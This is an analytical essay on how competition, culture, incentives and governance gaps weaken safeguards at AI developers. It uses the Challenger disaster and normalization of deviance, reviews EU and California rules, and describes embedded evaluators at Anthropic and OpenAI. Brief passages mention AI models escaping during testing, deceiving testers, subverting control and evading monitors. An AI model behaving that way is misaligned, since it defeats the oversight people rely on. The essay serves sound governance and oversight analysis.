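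OpenAI says the pressure is real. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI argued a developer who holds back alone can lose ground, and wrote that a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives. These statements are good evidence that executives think about their rivals, but they do little to show that any safeguard was weakened, because OpenAI made them while adding safeguards and would benefit from rules that slowed its competitors too.

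Dated records from inside a company would be more convincing. They could show how many days each model spent in testing, how many people worked on safety, what share of computing power the safety staff received, and which security exceptions managers approved. If these measures worsened in the weeks after rivals' releases and did not recover, even though the work had not become easier, race pressure would be the most likely explanation. If they worsened just as much when no rival had released anything, an investigator should look for the cause inside the company.

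## How can safety culture and incentives inside a developer weaken its safeguards?

A developer's safeguards may weaken when people inside the company slowly change what they regard as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986. People find something outside the limits they expected, study it and decide to accept it. If the next attempt goes well, they treat the wider limit as normal and judge the next surprise against it. The safeguard weakens with the approval of the people responsible for it, and nobody has to break a rule or knowingly take a gamble.

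### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one as a backup, sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in its June 1986 report that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both organizations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

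| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches | The next headquarters review did not hear of it, and flights continued |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | NASA accepted some erosion, because Thiokol put the maximum at 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches gone |
| January 1985, in cold weather | Gas had passed the first ring in a joint, and heat had reached a second ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
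| April 1985 | In one joint the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a "launch constraint", and a project manager waived it for each later flight |

The April 1985 ring had eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. At a hearing, the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested that this should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints too. The managers thought the ring had been faulty from the start and that putty had hidden the fault during the preflight leak test. They relied on a higher test pressure to prevent a repeat.

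But the air used to test the rings for leaks also blew holes in the putty, a separate layer of protection, and those holes let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent.

Both rings could also fail from the same cause. A 1977 test had shown that pressure bent the joint open, which could squeeze the first ring into the gap and lift the second off its seat. In December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the rings as a redundant pair. It then waived its own rule requiring redundancy, and several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

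On the evening before Challenger's last launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying, but their managers overruled them after a conference call with NASA. The people on the call compared the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage, and saw no pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or warmer. Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees. The commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

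### Mistake or misconduct?

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she began her research expecting misconduct, because the commission's report described managers who broke rules to launch on time. She then worked through an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. For instance, members of the commission took "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review.

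She argues that engineers and managers together came to believe that erosion was acceptable, with each successful flight becoming a precedent, and that their training and workplace made compromises between cost, schedule and safety seem ordinary. In her account, the structure of the organization then hid how serious the problem was, without anyone having to conceal it. Charts and arguments that took up a whole day at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. The engineers who opposed the last launch had written the earlier assessments that called the damage an acceptable risk.

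Vaughan may make the engineers sound more united than they were. In a 1977 memo, the NASA engineer Leon Ray called making "no change" to the joint unacceptable. Vaughan complains that the commission misreported this as a rejection of the whole design, but the commission's chapter on the joint quotes the memo correctly. The chapter also quotes a 1979 memo, drafted by Ray and signed by a colleague, which found Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". Some engineers objected early and strongly, even if they later accepted the risk.

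The two official inquiries into the Challenger accident disagreed about what managers knew. The Presidential Commission found that the people who decided to launch were unaware of the recent trouble with the O-rings. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found instead that all levels of shuttle management had received information about the flaws, and blamed poor technical decisions over several years. Vaughan's account partly reconciles these findings, since people can know about damage and still have learned to see it as routine. An investigator at an AI company should therefore check how the board interpreted a warning as well as whether it received one, because the board may have seen it as one more familiar problem.

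### Pressure from a timetable

NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but nine flights in 1985 already strained its staff and equipment. The Presidential Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch of Challenger. The House committee concluded that the drive for 24 flights had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and accepted that Congress, including the committee itself, had helped create the pressure. Both findings can be true, because a timetable can influence engineers for years without anyone ordering them to launch on the day.

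Vaughan looks further back, to budget cuts that made efficiency the measure of the shuttle's success. One manager told her he had spent far more time on parachute faults than on the booster joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas eroded O-rings in the joints "didn't have serious economic consequences".

This evidence qualifies the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that Challenger was lost when there was "no urgent need to compete or outperform rivals". The House committee described NASA as trying to turn itself into a "quasicompetitive business operation", and Vaughan adds that it had to compete for federal money. Thiokol also had rivals, but in its case competition was a reason for caution. In July 1985 its engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the joint problem soon.

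Chernobyl also involved production pressure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plant postponed its fatal safety test until late at night to keep supplying power to factories with quarterly quotas to meet. The night shift then ran the test without recognizing the hazard the delay had created.

NASA's flight schedule weakened training, maintenance and the study of warning signs all at once, though a diagram would show these as three separate layers of protection. The two flight simulators could train crews for only 12 to 15 flights a year, and training time was shrinking. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Engineers also had too little time to learn from one flight before the next. NASA held the final headquarters review for Challenger while the previous mission was still in orbit, and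 four days later inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found fresh O-ring damage.

### From NASA to AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They compare Challenger with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, and argue that all four now operate at AI developers.

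| Mechanism | Historical case | Claimed counterpart in AI | Support offered for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure, which makes cautious people prove that there is a danger | Challenger | Developers treat safety tests as obstacles to a release | Mostly theory, such as the mathematical race model by Armstrong and his co-authors |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger | Good test scores and uneventful releases pass for proof of safety | Research on the limits of benchmarks, and the escape of OpenAI models during testing in July 2026 |
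| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island, where operators handled small faults informally | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide | Public statements by staff who left |
| Erosion of independent oversight | 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety rules | The companies' published policies |

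The evidence is thinnest for production pressure. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted exactly as it did at NASA, but they cite no record of a release decision. Three of their four sources for the claim are the race model, a 2014 book about future superintelligence and a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race. These sources give reasons to expect such a shift but don't show that it has happened.

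The evidence on oversight is better, because the public policies show that developers largely judge themselves. But the comparison with Boeing is also loose here, because Boeing's regulator was once more independent and its oversight could weaken over time. AI developers never had a comparable regulator, so an explanation has to account for why nobody built that safeguard rather than why people slowly relaxed it.

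The word "deviance" causes a similar difficulty. NASA had a written standard that gas should not reach the rings, so an investigator can measure how far NASA departed from it. An AI developer may have no settled standard for how often a model can deceive its testers. Barkett and colleagues argue that this makes matters worse, because whatever companies already do becomes the standard. They may be right, but the lack of a standard also makes normalization harder to detect, because a company could be setting its first limit rather than loosening an old one.

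The most direct evidence comes from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders left OpenAI in 2024 and criticized it in public. According to Barkett and colleagues, several accounts by people who left AI developers describe standards slipping over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. This closely matches what Vaughan found. The evidence would be stronger if the accounts specified which test or limit slipped, when, and who agreed to it.

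All three historical cases ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to health care. If nearly every hazardous industry has it, finding it at an AI company is little help in judging how close that company is to an accident. Vaughan's theory has some support beyond hindsight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls her 1996 book prescient because NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. Earlier shuttles had survived similar strikes.

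Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof", since companies that are learning could also have departures and revise their policies. They propose a test based on companies' published revisions to their safety policies. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive. OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards would count as a sign of normalization. This is a good test, but a rival's release can also provide safety information, for example by showing that a feared capability does little harm in practice. Researchers would have to judge the reasons for each change as well as its date.

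### Six lessons from other disasters

Kroll and colleagues offer a broader list. The "AUC" in their title is the area under the curve, a common score for the accuracy of an AI system, and they argue that high scores of this kind do not make a system safe. They describe six "unlearned lessons" from earlier disasters:

- Organizations underestimate risk.
- Incentives reward growth and speed.
- Permanent rush uses up safety margins.
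- Staff hide bad news.
- Managers assume that safe components make a safe system.
- Designers push responsibility onto operators and users.

Silicon Valley Bank illustrates how an organization can reject bad news. When its risk department ran an internal test showing that the bank would be vulnerable if interest rates rose, the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors brought it down. Unlike NASA, which had widened its tolerance for damage, the bank changed how it measured the danger. An AI developer could do the same by replacing a test that its model keeps failing.

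Kroll and colleagues also give real cases involving AI. A system for allocating health care underestimated the needs of Black patients because its developers had used past spending as a measure of illness. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company ignored its own research on how Instagram's algorithm affected teenage girls. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a cyclist, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the cyclist.

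These cases are better evidence than a comparison with a rocket, but none of them concerns a safeguard against catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as an existential threat and say that it distracts from harm in existing systems. Anyone who uses their list to predict a catastrophe therefore goes further than they do. Some of their entries for present-day AI are also easier to check than others. An inspector can find out whether a safety review lacks the power to stop a release, but "AI race" framing is much harder to verify.

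They dismiss Reason's Swiss cheese model, describing it as one in which failure is "assumed to be random", but Reason rejected that view. Most of their six lessons would count as latent conditions in his theory, the kind of cause he used the model to explain.

### Habits that leave records

High reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. Their staff treat small irregularities as possible signs of a problem with the whole system. Managers value maintenance as well as new features, make clear who is responsible for each decision, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to assign blame. Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot install such a culture like an operating system, but several of these habits leave records that an inspector could read.

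The treatment of anomalies is probably the easiest part of a developer's safety culture to check. An inspector could trace each entry in the company's log of strange model behaviour and count how many the company closed without a repair. The same check at NASA would have found a serious case before the Challenger launch. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. A Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, later told the commission that he had proposed this "because I was asked to do it". NASA's managers testified that they had rejected the request, but five days before the launch an entry in the system still listed the problem as closed.

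Another habit is to decide in advance what will stop a release. Large internet companies do this through site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running. Each service has an "error budget", the amount of failure the company will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features once it is used up. Executives can often overrule them, but doing so has consequences, including a written review afterwards. An AI developer could use a similar rule for safety tests. An inspector would then check whether each threshold was set before the results came in, and list every exception to the rule.

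Records of dissent are harder to interpret. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that wants the release. An inspector could count how many objections changed a decision, but a count of zero might mean either that the company had no problems or that its staff had given up objecting. Appointing an official critic may not help much either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the role as a formality.

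The habits of reliable organizations may not fully transfer to AI developers. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes every day and learns quickly from mistakes, whereas an AI developer releases a new model every few months and may get no warning before a rare disaster. Studies of reliable organizations also start from those that succeeded, just as studies of disasters start from those that failed, so it is hard to tell which habits caused the outcomes.

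### What staff and companies stand to gain

Culture affects what people notice and regard as normal, while incentives affect what they gain or lose by acting on what they notice. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may understand a danger and go ahead anyway. The engineers Vaughan studied, however, believed that the earlier flights were safe. Training people to recognize normalization might have helped those engineers, but it would do little to change the manager's decision.

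The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA's contracts mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule targets and did too little to promote safety. It also found that engineers had recognized the faulty joint in time to redesign it, but that schedules and savings had taken priority. NASA kept flying with the old joint during a 27-month programme to correct it. The evidence on incentives at AI developers is less specific.

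Many AI companies pay staff partly in shares, whose value can rise after a successful release and fall after a delay. This gives a researcher a personal reason to accept a weaker test. A disaster would also hurt shareholders, which gives staff a reason for caution, but an employee who can sell next month bears little of a risk that may take years to appear. Neither Barkett and colleagues nor Kroll and colleagues connect share pay with a weakness in any particular safeguard.

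As in the "Weak Safety Culture" story, an agreement not to disparage the company can stop a warning from reaching outsiders. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign such an agreement. OpenAI then said it would drop the terms. The case shows that a leading developer gave employees an incentive to stay silent, but not that any specific danger went unreported because of it. Such evidence would be hard to find, since people who keep to these agreements are unlikely to reveal what they withheld.

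Revenue targets can make a delay count as someone's personal failure. Kroll and colleagues' examples of bad incentives in AI companies include targets that reward releases and growth, and safety reviews that cannot veto a product. The combination matters more than either part, because an ambitious sales target can do little harm if reviewers can block a release, and reviewers may manage well enough without a veto if nobody is in a hurry. Kroll and colleagues do not name a developer where a missed or threatened target led to a weaker safeguard.

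Spending commitments put pressure on a whole company to earn income from its models, which makes a long safety delay more expensive. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion of commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

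Such a commitment could be a latent condition even if signing it was sensible, because its effect on safety might appear only years later, when a model fails a test and the bills are due. The figures show the size of the obligation, but not that anyone shortened a test or released a model early because of it. A company can also use the same computers for safety research. To establish a link, an investigator would need evidence that the commitments came up in the discussion of a particular release.

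### Can outsiders measure culture?

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) distinguishes three aspects of culture at an AI developer. Risk culture shapes everyday decisions, speak-up culture lets employees raise concerns without fear, and the "tone at the top" is what senior leaders communicate about safety. Outsiders can hear some of what the leaders say, but everything else happens inside the company, often several levels below the people who speak in public.

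*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these qualities from companies' published policies. It gives xAI, the developer of the Grok models, 50 per cent for risk culture, largely because the company mentions surveys of its employees. But the quoted passage is about asking staff to predict developments in AI, such as capability gains and benchmark results. Such a survey might improve the company's forecasts, but it would not reveal whether anyone is afraid to report a bad test. xAI also gets 75 per cent for speak-up culture, because it promises anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Employees can cite that written promise if the company breaks it, but the score doesn't show whether anyone has dared to rely on it.

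A confidential survey about safety itself would be more useful. It could ask employees whether they had seen a manager ignore a concern or had kept one to themselves, though the answers would need careful reading. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the record of a 2024 workshop, the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. A company might face the same temptation if investors or regulators rewarded high survey scores. Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, added that people also keep quiet because of hierarchy or fear of seeming incompetent or negative.

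A small number of reported problems can therefore mean either that few occurred or that staff did not report them. One way to find out which is to compare staff reports with a separate record. Suppose automatic logs show 40 serious anomalies in a month and employees reported only 10 of them. Interviews could then focus on the other 30, to learn whether staff had missed them, thought them normal or been afraid to report them.

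Unlike company policies, statements by former employees can describe what happened in a particular meeting, but they come from a few people who were unhappy enough to leave and willing to speak. Several accounts that agree are stronger evidence than one if people gave them independently. Such accounts can show that a problem existed, but not how common it was.

Outsiders can misread an organization even when they have full access to it. The commission could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but by Vaughan's account it still misunderstood how NASA's engineers used words such as "waiver" and "catastrophe". Vaughan herself took more than a year to discover her own mistake about the rules. NASA might also have scored well on its published procedures in 1985, since it had a four-level review open to all, a system for tracking problems and a formal process for launch constraints.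 An outsider with access to an AI developer's internal records would learn more by following one anomaly through several releases than by checking procedures, because this would show whether the company repaired the cause or raised the limit on what it accepted.

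## Do rules, company frameworks and outside assessors look for latent conditions?

An outsider needs a company's internal records to trace an anomaly through several releases, but companies rarely volunteer them. Laws, companies' safety policies and their agreements with outside assessors determine who may see which records. A governance gap is a missing or weak rule, inspection or line of responsibility in these arrangements.

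A gap in a law or company policy is a latent condition if it leaves a lasting hole in an existing safeguard or lets such a hole go unnoticed. For example, if a company's policy requires tests but does not specify who may overrule a bad result, a manager in a hurry can do so, and the tests protect less than they seem to for as long as the policy stands. Other gaps only leave out a safeguard. If no law requires outside tests before a release, the public has one fewer safeguard, but the company's own tests are as good as before.

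Outside testers might catch a dangerous model, and they might also discover that the company's own tests are poor. If no rule requires outside testing, the public loses that layer of protection, and the poor tests, which are a latent condition, stay in use. A rule aimed at latent conditions therefore has to cover decisions about money, staff, deadlines and authority, as well as tests and filters.

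### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, a company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework, a written policy for managing these risks. The code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, contains ten commitments, the eighth of which is about the company's organization.

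Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, for managing each risk, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for assurance, which means checking whether the rest is adequate. They must also give the people responsible suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement covers the decisions that Reason put on the first plane of his 1990 drawing. A budget cut that left the monitoring team unable to read its alerts could breach the code even if the company had every listed safeguard in place.

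The same commitment covers culture. The chapter's signs of a healthy risk culture include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. They also include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use. An inspector can check the surveys and channels in the company's records, but tone and incentives are more open to dispute. A company can also choose which signs to rely on.

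The chapter is less thorough on independent review and incidents. It generally requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. These evaluators examine the model rather than the company's management. The chapter also mentions outside auditors of the company's processes, but lets the company decide when they are appropriate.

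A signatory must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and the report must include an analysis of root causes. The analysis centres on the model's outputs and what led to them, including failures of safeguards. A company could explain how a filter failed without mentioning that the filter's maintainers had moved to another project. The chapter also calls for patterns connected with the incident, such as data on near misses, which could help an inspector notice a lasting weakness.

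The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce them, including with fines. The AI Office can therefore ask a signatory for documents and question their contents. It can establish fairly easily whether a named person is responsible for a risk, but it would need to trace particular decisions to judge whether that person had enough money and authority. The public can check much less, because the company sends the full documents to the AI Office and publishes summaries at most.

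### California's law and its whistleblowers

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers both internal use and release of their models, and describe the governance practices they use to make sure staff follow it. The law sets no standard for those practices. It requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require an outside audit.

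A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the legal meaning of "violation" remains unclear. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a commitment to six weeks of testing is much easier to break than a statement that they "may consider" further tests. If they respond by writing vaguer frameworks, the weaknesses the rule was meant to expose will be harder to see.

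SB 53's whistleblower protections could expose more latent conditions, because staff know about budgets and deadlines that never appear in a published framework. The law forbids retaliation against covered employees and forbids contracts that stop them from making protected reports to the authorities. Under it, the non-disparagement agreement in the "Weak Safety Culture" story could not lawfully have kept the risk officer from going to California's attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

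But the law covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not protect a product engineer who sees a safety test dropped to meet a launch date. The employee's report must also concern either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A latent condition seldom looks like a specific danger while it is still latent. An employee who complains that the monitoring team has lost half its staff would have a stronger claim to protection if the company's framework had promised a certain number of staff, but few companies would make that promise.

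SB 53's incident reports will not fill this gap, because they need not analyse causes. A developer has 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, a short description and the reason the event counts as a critical incident.

### What twelve companies promise

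Both laws build on the companies' frameworks, so they depend heavily on how good those frameworks are. In December 2025, staff at SaferAI, a research organization, published scores for twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

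The last column below gives the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Best of the twelve, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The typical company scored about as poorly on governance as on the technical criteria, but the two areas differ in the strongest commitments any company has made. The SaferAI team suggests that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, companies can more reasonably blame a lack of knowledge for weak risk analysis than for the absence of an audit department.

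Several of the missing commitments would help reveal latent conditions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described something similar in detail. Most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto, and several measure risk partly against what competitors do. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without publishing a list of changes or the reasons for them. Outsiders would therefore have little evidence for applying the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, which is whether revisions follow new safety information or rivals' moves.

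All these scores, like xAI's marks for culture, reflect what companies have put in writing. The criteria are also partly the evaluation team's own, since Siméon Campos, first author of the risk management framework behind them, worked on the evaluation. Some companies may have revised their frameworks since 2025. The evaluation is good evidence of what outsiders could hold these companies to at the time, but much weaker evidence of how the companies behaved.

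### Outsiders with desks inside

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He wrote that they would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments, report incidents" and help assess training processes as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

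A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

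| Assessor | What it may see | Limits on what it publishes | Are organizational causes in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require some redactions | Yes, if the work follows Amodei's pledge |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and talks with researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not directly; its questions are about models that subvert control |
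| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Not directly; it looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses | Partly; it judges how good the tests are |
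| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | It plans to publish lessons, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No |

Most of the outside assessors' work at OpenAI is designed to find holes in its tests and monitoring. Transluce may conclude that a test for deception misses half the cases, and METR may find behaviour that the monitors overlooked. Either finding would be valuable, but neither assessor is asked to find out whether a deadline, a small budget or an honest technical mistake made the test poor. OpenAI could then repair the test without addressing whatever had weakened it.

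Before its pilot began, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, for many risks, how a company handles and controls a model matters as much as the model itself. Its examples are whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. The pilot described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has a narrower scope. Six staff will spend four months on four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

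*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of Apollo's conditions, which bars it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes the organizational cause of a gap in safeguards harder to publish than the gap itself. Apollo could establish from a log that a monitor was off for a week, but often only a person can explain that a manager had it turned off to meet a deadline. The condition does protect OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo may report that the company declined to confirm something.

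These assessors also see only what OpenAI allows. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the arrangements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Transluce will at least publish which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, so readers will have reason to be suspicious about a subject if the refusals cluster around it.

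Gyges doubts that METR is a real check on Anthropic, even with its wider access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The last objection seems the strongest. A bank supervisor has the public authority to make a bank open its books, but METR depends on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic could withdraw that permission when an inspection would be most useful, such as during a close race or a shortage of money.

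### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR's 2026 work on Anthropic is the best test so far of what such an inspection can do. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Safeguards designed for one pace of progress may be too slow for a faster one, so if a company underestimates its pace, all of its safeguards could become inadequate at once.

METR had already reviewed a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its current models automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, largely because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Part of the report's evidence was a small survey of staff about their use of the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but it made the report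 more reassuring, and whoever checked the report inside the company had missed it.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was a speed-up factor of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

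The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it can change policy when a threshold is involved. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if it triggers early, so a habit of rounding towards reassurance would weaken it even if every published sentence were literally true. Two reports are too few to show such a habit, and METR's conclusions about them do not depend on one.

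METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

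Outsiders can see only part of the evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Brinsa, the METR team was not unanimous about the main estimate, and its judgement also drew on evidence that readers cannot see.

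### When rivals are the reason for secrecy

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the missing parts include an analysis of what might slow further acceleration.

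A British House of Commons committee then asked why the report had been redacted. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

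Competition weakened a safeguard in this case, and the evidence for each step is unusually good. The company redacted details of an outside assessment, which made it harder for the public to check. The company itself named rivals as the reason and admitted the effect. No comparable record exists for the shortened tests and lost staff that critics attribute to the race. The case also fits the wider meaning of a latent condition, because the decision to redact may well have been right. If the details had helped other companies go faster, publishing them would have intensified the race that the assessment was about.

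The race model by Armstrong and his co-authors supports Anthropic's decision. But the compromise of publishing safety tests while keeping progress secret fails here, because regulators could use the data on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research as a warning and competitors could use them as a guide. More informative data would be more useful to both.

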